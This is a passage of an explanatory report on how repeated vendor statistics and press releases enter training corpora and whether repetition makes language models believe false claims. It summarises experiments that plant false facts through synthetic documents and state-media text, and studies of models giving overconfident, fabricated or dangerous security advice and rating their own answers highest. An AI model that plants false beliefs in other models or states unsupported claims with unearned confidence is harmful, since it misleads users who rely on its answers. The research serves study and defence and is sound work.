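So changing one word in twenty is usually enough to keep MinHash from detecting a copied press release. MinHash is also likely to miss a shortened copy. If a site posts only the first half, word for word, its copy shares 200 of the 400 runs, and MinHash has a 5% chance of detecting it. AAP's copy of the PR Newswire release was close enough to the original that MinHash would probably detect it.

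MinHash can also match documents that aren't near-copies. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl and colleagues checked 53,490 non-identical pairs that MinHash had matched between their German texts and other corpora. Depending on the corpora, only 19% to 67% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.8 or more. Some of the documents that Trend Micro's team removed may therefore have been merely similar, such as product pages built on the same template.

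Chatbots can now reword text in seconds. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for AI-written text in 537,413 corporate press releases. They estimated that by September 2024, AI had written or substantially changed about 24% of the text on Newswire and 16% on PR Newswire. The same method gave false positives of 2–3% for releases from before ChatGPT. The estimates levelled off in 2024, possibly because newer models' writing is harder to detect.

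Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 27.5% on the domains least connected to the rest of the web, which include many small businesses' sites, and 11.6% on the most central domains. A reseller's blog is more likely to be on one of the least connected domains.

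Neither study shows how much of this text is reworded marketing or how many sites republish a typical press release. But companies use AI to write releases, and resellers can just as easily use it to rewrite them. Corpora built from recent crawls may therefore contain more of the repetition that MinHash misses.

### Marketing in whole corpora

The most direct measure of marketing in training data comes from Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*. They trained small models to label documents on 18 properties, one of which is commercial bias, meaning how far commercial interests shape a document. It has five levels:

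| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | No sign of commercial influence | Academic papers, objective journalism |
| Minimal | Mentions products but stays objective | Balanced product reviews |
| Moderate | Mixes information with promotion | Useful company blogs, sponsored articles with real content |
| Heavy | Mainly promotion, with some information | Marketing articles disguised as information |
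| Pure marketing | Nothing of value beyond the promotion | Sales pages, brochures |

The team has published labels for over three billion documents, about half of them from FineWeb2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb. Commercial bias was among the properties that varied most between the six FineWeb2 languages they compared, although the same software had cleaned the text in all of them. Even the top quality tier of the English corpus Nemotron-CC contains some documents in the two highest levels of commercial bias, so quality filters don't remove all marketing.

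*RefinedGAW* (Idahl et al.) uses these labels to compare German corpora. In the German part of FineWeb2, documents with heavy or pure marketing contain 143.7 billion of the 381.5 billion tokens, or 38%. That is more than six times as many as documents about academic research contain. By number of documents, the marketing share is 35% in both this corpus and HPLT 3.0, another corpus of web pages. It is 16% in a corpus of PDFs and about 1% on the university websites. Developers can therefore greatly reduce the share of marketing by choosing different sources.

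Studies that sort web pages by type suggest a smaller share. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. Four of them are plainly promotional or often so:

| Format | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% |
| Organisations' news, including press releases | 3.4% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% |
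| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% |
| Total | 18.8% |

The total is half the German figure, but the two measure different things. A format describes the kind of page, and marketing comes in many formats. A post such as Astra's list of 55 small-business attack statistics would probably count as a "listicle", and a sponsored article could count as news. But the four formats also include pages from universities, charities and government agencies, and a university's course description counts as a product page. The true marketing share of this corpus could therefore be above or below 18.8%.

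*Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) classified documents from more than 90 Common Crawl crawls up to August 2023. Homepages, news articles and blogs together made up over 65% of them. This count does not show how many of the documents are marketing, because the homepages include those of private individuals as well as those of companies and products.

### What the labels miss

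The commercial bias label describes a document's tone and purpose, not where its figures come from. Larkfield's press release would probably rate as heavy. The trade journalist's version, "Six in ten firms breached by phishing", reads like ordinary news and might well rate as none or minimal. A developer who filtered by this label would then keep the article, which misreports the survey, and remove the release that names it. The filter would also keep Aguilar's statement for the Securities and Exchange Commission, even though the statement repeated the unsourced claim about small businesses closing.

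The German figure of 38% also excludes the moderate level, which covers useful company blogs and sponsored articles, and probably many vendors' survey reports. The share of text that companies wrote or paid for could therefore be well above 38%. A smaller error inflates the figure, because it includes every token of a marketing-heavy document, including any neutral passages.

The labels may also be wrong. Idahl and colleagues trained the propella models on labels from large commercial models, then compared propella's labels for 3,000 documents with those of another such model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The largest propella model scored 0.779 for agreement across all the properties tested, where 1 would be perfect. People labelled only a small part of the training data and none of the test set. If all these models tend to mistake a polished survey report for objective research, the test would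 not reveal it, a risk the team acknowledges.

Such errors could change the totals considerably. Suppose the model wrongly labels 15% of ordinary documents as marketing-heavy and misses 10% of the marketing-heavy ones. If the true share were 27%, the model would correctly label 24% of all documents as marketing-heavy and wrongly add another 11%, for a total of 35%, the share it reported for German FineWeb2. These error rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown because nobody has compared the German labels with human judgements. But errors of this size could not explain the gap between 35% on the general web and 1% on university websites, so the comparison is more reliable than either number alone.

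Wettig and colleagues also relied on a model as judge. Their classifier was trained to imitate Meta's Llama 3.1, and it matched Llama's format labels in 92% of the cases where Llama was confident. That figure measures how well the classifier copies Llama, not how often Llama is right.

### Counting the marketing in security text

No known study measures how much of the security text in a training corpus is marketing, and the German figure of 38% is a weak guide. Much security text contains little marketing, such as vulnerability databases, software manuals and answers on technical forums, which would lower the share. But the security industry is large, and its firms publish constantly to attract customers, which would raise it. A share between 20% and 60% would be unsurprising.

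The existing propella labels could give a better answer, since they include one for the security sector and one for press releases. Idahl and colleagues have already labelled six languages of FineWeb2, so for those someone would only need to select the security documents and count how many fall into each level of commercial bias. For ordinary English web pages, the published labels cover only the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, so more documents would need labelling first. The 125 million in RedSage's selection would be a good place to start. At the speed Idahl and colleagues report, about 10.3 hours per million documents on one Nvidia H100 chip, labelling them would take roughly 1,300 hours, or less than a day on 64 chips.

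It would also be useful for people to read 1,000 randomly chosen documents from that selection. The marketing share in this sample would usually be within three percentage points of the share in the whole selection. The readers could also check the model's labels and record who wrote or paid for each document. The labels don't include that information, which matters more than tone for vendors' statistics.

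Measuring repetition would take two more counts. The same text at the same web address is usually a recrawl, and the same text on different sites has been republished, so comparing the addresses of near-copies would separate recrawling from syndication. To find reworded claims, researchers could search for sentences that mention small businesses, 60% and six months, then count how many different sites carry the claim and how many of them name a source.

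## Does repetition make a model believe a claim?

Repetition can make a model give a false answer to a question it used to get right. When researchers train models on a mix of true and false versions of the same facts, the models give false answers more often as the false share of the text grows. No known experiment has tested this on vendor statistics, which differ from the test facts in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect.

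Researchers use "believe" as shorthand for how a model behaves. The model may give a claim a higher probability than the alternative, state it in answers, or rely on it in other tasks, and it can do one of these without the others.

### Why training rewards common claims

In pretraining, the model's penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 100 pages contain the words "The share of small businesses that close within six months of a cyberattack is". On 90 of them the next word is "60%", and on ten it is "unknown". If the model gives "60%" a probability of *q* and "unknown" the rest, its average penalty is

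$$L(q) = -0.9 \ln q - 0.1 \ln(1-q)$$

The penalty is lowest, at 0.33, when *q* is 0.9. If a model gave "60%" a probability of only 0.1, for the good reason that nobody has found a study behind it, the penalty would be 2.08, and training would push the probability back towards 0.9. In general, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

The formula has no term for who wrote the pages, so the best value of *q* is 0.9 whether ninety research teams measured the figure separately or ninety resellers copied one infographic. But the best prediction can depend on the rest of the page. If vendors' blogs say "60%" and sceptical journalists say "unknown", the model lowers its penalty by predicting "60%" on pages that read like a vendor's blog and "unknown" on pages that read like journalism.

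Real models only approximate these frequencies, because they also have to fit trillions of other tokens. A model may not learn a claim that appears on only three pages. The number of pages therefore affects whether the model learns a claim at all, and the claim's share of the pages on its subject affects whether the model gives it a higher probability than the alternatives.

### Counting copies as evidence

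A person can overrate a repeated claim by treating each copy as a new piece of evidence. Suppose the odds that a vendor's figure is roughly right are 1 to 9, or 10%, before anyone reports it. A report of a survey doubles the odds to 2 to 9, which is 18%. Ten websites then carry the report. A reader who counts them as ten separate surveys doubles the odds ten times and becomes almost certain:

| Reports counted as separate | Odds that the figure is right | Probability |
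|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |

Ten copies of one survey justify the same 18% confidence in its claim as a single copy, because repetition alone adds no evidence, whereas ten separate surveys of that quality would justify 99%. Copies could add a little evidence if editors checked the figure before republishing it. If each of the nine extra sites raised the odds that the claim is true by 2%, the probability would rise from 18% to 21%.

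This calculation illustrates a mistake in reasoning, not how a neural network works, since a network doesn't multiply odds. Under the penalty formula, a model could give a very high probability to a claim it learned from a single page, if no other page contradicted it. But neither the formula nor the careless reader distinguishes ten copies from ten measurements.

### Mixing true and false statements

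Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested what happens when false facts enter a model's continued training. They started with Qwen2.5 models that had finished pretraining, in four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They then trained these models further on text about 52 well-known facts. Each fact had a true version and a plausible false one, such as 79 or 78 for the atomic number of gold, and both appeared in the style of news, forum posts, social media, encyclopedias and academic papers. The researchers varied how much of the text was false:

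| False share of the training text | False answers | False share of clear answers, if 30% were unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90% or 100% | 55–64% | 79–91% |

The last column is approximate because typically 25–35% of the answers matched neither version. Among the answers that did match one, the percentage that were false stayed fairly close to the percentage of the text that was false, much as the penalty formula predicts. It was lower when all the text was false, probably because the models retained some of what they had learned in pretraining. According to the paper's abstract, over 55% of answers flip when 50–100% of the text is false, but the detailed results show that level only when at least 90% is false.

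As the share of false claims rose, the models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one, often abruptly after long stretches without change. Unclear answers did not become more common. This is bad for calibration, because a model trained on conflicting claims should become less certain.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ruled out the effect of earlier knowledge by training models from scratch on mathematical problems with both right and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule and were as common as the right ones, the models usually had no preference, even at 3 billion parameters. The models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

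Random errors had less influence. An 86-million-parameter model trained on four different random errors for every right solution gave the right one 36% of the probability, although it made up 20% of the solutions.

Syndication spreads the same error across many pages. Suppose 40 web pages give the right figure for some risk and 60 give a wrong one. If the 60 pages draw on six surveys with different wrong figures, ten pages per survey, the right figure is still the most common. If all 60 copy one press release, its wrong figure is the most common. A model that matched these frequencies would favour the right figure in the first case and the wrong one in the second, though 60% of the pages are wrong in both.

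Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, and his models slightly preferred the truth to one of his false rules. A rule of arithmetic also applies to thousands of problems, whereas a model must learn a false statistic as an isolated fact. The Wikipedia part of his study is closer to the case of a false statistic. He swapped names consistently in half of the text, so that every "France" became "Japan", and the models did not learn to prefer the correct version there either.

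### Planting false documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each false fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents that took it for granted, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the combined set.

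The model also used such facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually kept to them when a second model argued against them. It did so even after the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were less robust.

Models typically came to believe false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, repeating a small set of documents many times worked about as well as using a much larger set of different ones, which suggests that literal copies can produce much of the effect. Rewordings of a single text were enough to change answers to direct questions, but varied documents mattered more for getting the model to use the claim elsewhere. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made almost no difference.

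In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found a similar gap between repeating a claim and using it. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". On direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 96–100% of the time. They then had a simple program pick a country's capital from eight options, using only a model's yes-or-no answers to questions about groups of cities. Compared with equal training on true statements, training on false ones made the program choose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. A model that confidently states a false figure may therefore rely on it less than its direct answer suggests.

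A survey figure most resembles the plausible claims in these experiments. Few people know from memory how many small businesses suffer a phishing breach, so a model has little knowledge that would conflict with Larkfield's 62%. But Slocum and colleagues made half of the training documents false, whereas forty web pages of 500 tokens each would make up two billionths of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Reprints could still have an effect, since models learn many facts that each make up a tiny share of such a corpus. However, planting experiments can't show how many reprints would make a model believe a vendor's figure.

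### Repeating a claim in the prompt

An older line of research repeats a false claim in the prompt, the text a user gives the model, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, first found trivia questions that each model could answer. They then placed a false statement before each question up to ten times:

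| Times the false statement appeared | GPT-4o: correct answers | LLaMA-2-13B: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 71.0% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 15.8% |

The second copy reduced GPT-4o's accuracy more than the next eight combined. As repetition made the models less accurate, they also became more confident, assigning higher probabilities to their wrong answers. Some of this may have been compliance with the user, since GPT-4o still got 81% right after ten repetitions when the prompt asked for the "true" answer. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be less affected by repetition.

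A false claim in the prompt stops affecting the model when the conversation ends, and its source can remain visible. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compares putting false facts in the prompt with training on them, mainly using Qwen3-8B. When a false fact was in the prompt, the original model sometimes went along with it but almost always mentioned where it came from. Versions trained on 10,000 documents about a false fact presented it as their own knowledge and held to it more firmly when a user objected. So a model is more likely to lose track of a claim's source when it learns the claim in training than when it reads it in the prompt.

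Whether models treat common claims as true is a separate question. *On Fact and Frequency* (van de Sande, Acar and colleagues, 2025) took climate claims that three models had correctly called false and reworded them to sound uncertain. The models no longer called the reworded claims false in about 25% of cases overall, and in about half of cases for wordings such as "It is believed that". With such wordings, the change isn't necessarily an error, because it may be true that people believe a false claim.

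The researchers also asked each model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how frequently people make such statements. Models were less likely to call a claim false when their estimate was higher. A ten-point higher estimate was associated with roughly double the odds of not calling the claim false in the GPT-4o family, and 28% higher odds in LLaMA 3. This is weak evidence about repetition in training, because nobody counted how often the claims appeared in the training data. A claim's wording could have affected both the model's frequency estimate and its judgment of the claim.

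### Real posts and state media

Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The posts presented all of the legal action as arson arrests, as the trade journalist presented Larkfield's "incident of any kind" as a breach.

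The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text, and then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 included the claim that people had been arrested for arson. Only three answers included it after training on corrected versions of the posts, and one did after training on neutral text. The samples are small, and results varied across the three training runs on the original posts, from two to eight of the 12 answers in each run.

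Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, and some gave 13 or 133 arrests. In a follow-up with rewritten passages, the words "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the wrong number, 183, but described charges correctly led to no such claims. A tester who searched a model's answers for "62%" could likewise miss that it had learned to call every phishing incident a breach.

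The nearest parallel to syndication in real training data is Chinese state media, which distributes scripted articles to many newspapers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues) found text matching these articles in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models could complete 3–10% of distinctive phrases from such articles, which suggests that their training data included such text too.

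Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2 further on state media. After 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government response than the original model nearly 80% of the time when they asked in Chinese. This is good evidence that coordinated text can influence a model without any attempt to hack its training. But the test measured how favourably the model wrote about a government, not whether it accepted a false number. State media's claims may also be contradicted less often in Chinese than a vendor's claims are in English.

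### Claims against corrections

A corpus that contains the 60% claim about small businesses may also contain Nextgov's investigation and the National Cybersecurity Alliance's disavowal. The mixing experiments suggest that the ratio of repetitions to corrections matters a great deal. If 285 pages repeated a false claim and 15 corrected it, 95% of the pages would be wrong, and at that level most answers in Churina and colleagues' tests were false. Deduplication could shift that ratio either way, depending on whether the claims or the corrections have more near-copies.

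Corrections of unsourced figures also have a disadvantage that the experiments do not reproduce. In the tests, the false answer competed with a true one of the same kind, such as 78 with 79. Nobody knows what share of small businesses close after a cyberattack, so a correction has no better number to offer. It usually quotes the wrong figure to reject it, which gives the model one more example of the claim. A model trained on the whole page can learn that the rejection follows, but no known experiment measures how many rejections offset a given number of repetitions.

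Removing a false claim is less effective than training on the truth. In one test, Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text that didn't mention the affected countries, and the number of prompts to which the models gave the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on correct statements reversed most of the false answers but did not always repair the decisions that depended on them. When false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of comparisons. Yet their accuracy in the card game was 10.8%, no better than guessing, compared with 88.4% for models that had never seen the false statements. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they do on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

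Slocum and colleagues tested models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones held the planted false beliefs at least as strongly as the smaller ones. The planting experiments therefore offer little support for the idea that larger models learn both a claim and its refutation, and give the refutation when it matters. But the planted documents all agreed with one another, so the models had no new refutations to learn from. On the open web, a larger model might retain a single good investigation that a smaller one would miss.

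More pretraining doesn't reliably help either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which a model is given examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then has to classify surprising truths and common misconceptions as true or false. The model's ability to distinguish true claims from ones that only sound true rose and fell during pretraining instead of steadily improving.

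A model that has learned both may also answer differently depending on the question. Slocum and colleagues' model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when they asked it to criticise a text. A chatbot might similarly reject the 60% claim when someone asks whether it is true, because that question resembles a fact-check. It might still repeat the claim when someone asks for advice about email filters, as the dentist did, because that question resembles a vendor's blog.

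## How accurate and how confident are models on security questions?

The best models of 2026 answer most everyday security questions well, but in most tests that measured confidence, models were more confident than their accuracy justified. None of these tests was designed to check whether chatbots repeat figures such as the 60% claim about small businesses.

### Misconceptions and FAQs, 2023–24

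In *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) collected 122 public misconceptions from academic studies, such as the belief that websites using HTTPS, which encrypts the connection to a site, are trustworthy. In March 2023 they asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and Google's Bard whether each misconception was true. ChatGPT agreed with 16.4% of the false claims and Bard with 26.2%, an average of 21.3%.

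They then collected five answers per misconception, first with the same wording and then with different wordings. The average error rate rose to 32.6%, but much of the increase comes from the scoring. If even one of the five answers agreed with the misconception, it counted as an error, so a model that agreed at random in 5% of its answers would have an error rate of 23%. Rewording also made some difference, as the error rate over five answers averaged 28.7% for identical questions and 36.5% for reworded ones.

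The researchers also asked for sources. ChatGPT, which had no web access, gave 946 web addresses, and 67.7% of them led to pages that had apparently never existed. Of the working links they checked that came with wrong answers, only about a tenth led to pages with false information, and about a quarter led to pages with the correct information. So an address that a model gives after answering is poor evidence of where it learned a claim.

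Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4's open-ended security advice in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*. They took questions from the FAQs of more than 50 organisations, added some of their own, and spent six months rating GPT-4's answers to 900 of them. They rated 73% of the answers fully accurate and 68% thorough. Only 415 answers (46%) were accurate, thorough, relevant and direct. GPT-4 did worse when a question named a product, platform or company.

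The researchers also gave Llama 3 and Gemini the questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly, and found the same kinds of error in all three models:

| Error | Answers affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete menu steps | 169 | Sending Safari users to a menu item that no longer exists |
| Outdated password advice | 65 | Telling people to change passwords regularly |
| Missing threats | 34 | Advising a backup before removing malware, which may copy infected files |
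| Overselling security technology | 19 | Recommending a VPN, which encrypts internet traffic, against phishing |
| Too much trust in HTTPS | 15 | Calling a site legitimate because it has a padlock icon |

Prakash and colleagues suspected that marketing text in the training data caused some of these errors, partly because the answers resembled product websites, but they said they couldn't confirm this without seeing the data. Their counts suggest marketing was not the main problem. Wrong menu steps were nine times as common as overselling, and the outdated password advice had once been official guidance.

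However, their method could have missed some marketing claims. They counted security vendors among their trusted sources, and for simple questions they often checked the answer against the page the question came from. If a vendor's FAQ exaggerated what a product could do, they might have rated a model accurate for repeating the exaggeration.

### Models of 2026

Two studies from June 2026 come closest to repeating this work on recent models. Both used new questions and new scoring, so the difference between their results and the 2024 results doesn't measure progress.

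For *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) adapted 450 questions from Reddit posts. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each question, with points for including useful facts and for avoiding listed mistakes. Another model used the guides to grade 40,500 answers from 18 models. The average score was 82%, and GPT 5.0 did best with 87%. Newer versions were mostly no better than their predecessors, scoring between three points lower and two points higher, except for Qwen, which improved by 16 points.

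An 82% score is less impressive than it sounds, because even an empty answer would earn points for avoiding mistakes. In the published scoring guide for a question about the anonymity network Tor, 8 of the 21 points for factual content are for leaving out things an answer should not say, so an empty answer would score 38% on that part.

About 14% of the answers scored below 65%, and some of these were dangerous. One answer advised a person hiding from an abuser to visit a shop in disguise, on the grounds that abusers rarely go to stores at midday. Many answers to another question recommended copying a sensitive file into an encrypted vault without mentioning that the original would still be on the disk. Other advice was merely expensive, such as throwing away a device that might have malware.

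Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, used 270 questions that people had really put to chatbots, and asked each model every question ten times. The table gives the share of questions on which a model averaged at least 7 out of 10, which the researchers call good, and the share on which its ten answers were mostly consistent:

| Model | Good answers | Consistent answers |
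|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47% | 97% |

The three commercial models could search the web, so their scores don't measure how much they learned in training. They also graded all the answers, and GPT 5.5 and Gemini each rated its own answers highest. Kim and colleagues averaged the three sets of grades to reduce this bias. The bias could still have inflated the top scores, but it is unlikely to explain the large gap between GPT 5.5 and Llama 4.

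Llama 4 was the most consistent model and the least accurate. A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so consistency does not show that an answer is correct, though people often take it as a sign of knowledge.

Answers about HTTPS give a rough idea of how models have changed. In 2024 models told people to trust a site because of its padlock. In 2026 Kim and colleagues asked Claude whether HTTPS makes a site safe and found a contradiction over a finer point. Claude said in one answer that HTTPS both encrypts the connection and validates the site's domain name, and insisted in another that it only encrypts. The first answer is right, but both scored at least 9 out of 10. A grader that misses such an error would probably also miss a plausible statistic with no study behind it.

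### Confidence on threat reports

Mezzi and colleagues measured confidence, which neither of the 2026 studies did, on work that security analysts do. They used 350 reports about attacks by 86 hacking groups, averaging about 3,000 words each, and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on two tasks. In the first, a model read a report and extracted the group's name, the campaign, the software flaws and the method of attack. In the second, it received a group's name and description and had to recall other facts, such as the group's country.

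The researchers measured calibration only for GPT-4o, the only one of the three models whose token probabilities were available. They calculated the confidence in an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If a group's name has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the confidence is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Longer names therefore tend to get lower confidence, even when the model is just as likely to be right.

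Each cell below gives the expected calibration error, then the Brier score. Zero is best for both.

| Task and item | No examples | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract: campaign | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Extract: group | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Extract: software flaws | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.18 / 0.21 |
| Extract: attack method | 0.13 / 0.46 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.58 |
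| Recall: goals | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.08 / 0.05 |
| Recall: type of group | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.48 / 0.49 |
| Recall: country | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.29 |
| Recall: software flaws | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.91 / 0.98 |
| Recall: attack method | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.87 / 1.00 |

Putting worked examples in the prompt raised the calibration error for seven of the nine items. So did fine-tuning, which means training the model further on similar tasks with correct answers. The worst result came from GPT-4o, which recalled almost none of the flaws the groups had exploited after it was fine-tuned. Its calibration error of 0.91 means that it gave wrong answers with almost complete confidence.

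The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Mezzi and colleagues kept 30% of the data for testing, which is about 105 reports and, if they split the groups the same way, only 26 groups, so a change of a few hundredths could be due to chance. Some pairs of scores are also inconsistent. A Brier score of 1.00 requires a model to be completely certain and wrong every time, which would make its calibration error 1.00 too, not the reported 0.87. The researchers may have counted answers differently for the two measures, since one attack can involve several methods. Most of the increases after fine-tuning are too large for these problems to explain.

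Giving security advice differs from extracting facts from a threat report, which contains the answer, or naming a hacking group's country, which a reference database lists. The answer to the dentist's question about an email filter can't be looked up, because it depends on what she already has, what she can afford and which risks matter most to her. She also sees only the model's words, whereas Mezzi and colleagues measured hidden probabilities. Recalling facts about hacking groups is closer to quoting a statistic, since both require the model to produce a specific fact from memory. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a good result on either task would not have shown that it gives good advice.

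### Can models judge their own answers?

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) tested three models and found that they consistently overestimated how likely their own code was to be secure. Changing how randomly the models chose their words made little difference. A company that skipped human review whenever a model was at least 80% confident would therefore let some insecure code through.

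Models can be well calibrated on security questions when they are given the relevant data. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a test on three cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for AI systems). For two of them, the researchers showed a model the success rates of all the AI agents but one and asked it to estimate the missing rate. Across the three benchmarks, the calibration error was only 0.016 to 0.041. The dentist's chatbot has no comparable data, because nobody has a reliable table of what happened to practices like hers.

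Calibration also depends on how difficult the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) included a set of questions that models had to answer to within a given number of years. With a 20-year margin, the models were underconfident, reporting 80.5% confidence but answering correctly 92% of the time. As the margin shrank and the questions became harder, the models moved towards overconfidence because their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. Stated confidence tracked accuracy better in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

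*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer, and scored the confidence they stated. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so choosing a model for its accuracy doesn't ensure good calibration. Several models had worse Brier scores than the 0.19 a person would get by guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

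Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" may not help much either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that a model was consistently more confident in an answer it had given than in the same answer from a user. For some wrong answers, its confidence was close to zero when the user gave them and as high as 60% when the model did. The dentist might get a more realistic assessment by pasting the advice into a new conversation as something she had read, although none of these studies tested that with security advice.

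### Why models answer when they should abstain

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models state falsehoods confidently. The first arises in pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

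Many details of security products are like this. The location of a setting in an obscure antivirus program may appear on a single page and then change with the next update. This could be one reason GPT-4 did badly on questions about particular products.

The second reason is that most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It can expect 73 points if it guesses, compared with 70 if it admits ignorance. Developers who choose the version with the higher score will choose the one that guesses.

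A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing pays only when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. In the example, guessing would now earn 73 − 27 = 46 points, and admitting ignorance would still earn 70. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of three points and to 90% with a penalty of nine.

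In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 4,326 factual questions and told them how the answers would be scored. The models declined more often when the penalty for a wrong answer was larger, but not often enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

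Developers rarely publish calibration figures, so outsiders can't easily tell whether newer models have improved. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) states that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models but still hallucinates. A lower hallucination rate doesn't tell a user how far to trust the model's confident answers.

This theory explains invented facts better than repeated ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counts anything the training text could contain as a "fact", whether or not it is true. By that definition, a model that repeats the 60% claim isn't hallucinating, because it is reproducing its training data accurately. Kalai and colleagues' later work distinguishes true statements from false ones, but its main results assume that the training data contain no errors.

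The difference also affects the remedy. Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer a question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors because a model that makes up a birthday will often make up a different one the second time. The method would probably do little against the 60% claim, because a model that has learned the claim from hundreds of pages is likely to say 60% both times.

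### A test for unsourced figures

People in the security industry already say that chatbots repeat bad statistics. MSP Success, for example, describes an AI tool repeating the 60% claim as one step in the claim's spread, but doesn't name the tool or report a test. This is plausible given the effects of repetition on models in experiments, but the evidence is anecdotal. A proper test would not be difficult to run.

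Testers would first look for the study behind each figure and sort the figures into four groups:

| Group | What the search finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Well sourced | A study that measured what the figure describes | 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 study involved a third party |
| Distorted | A study that measured something else | Only 5% of organizations fully trust their security vendors |
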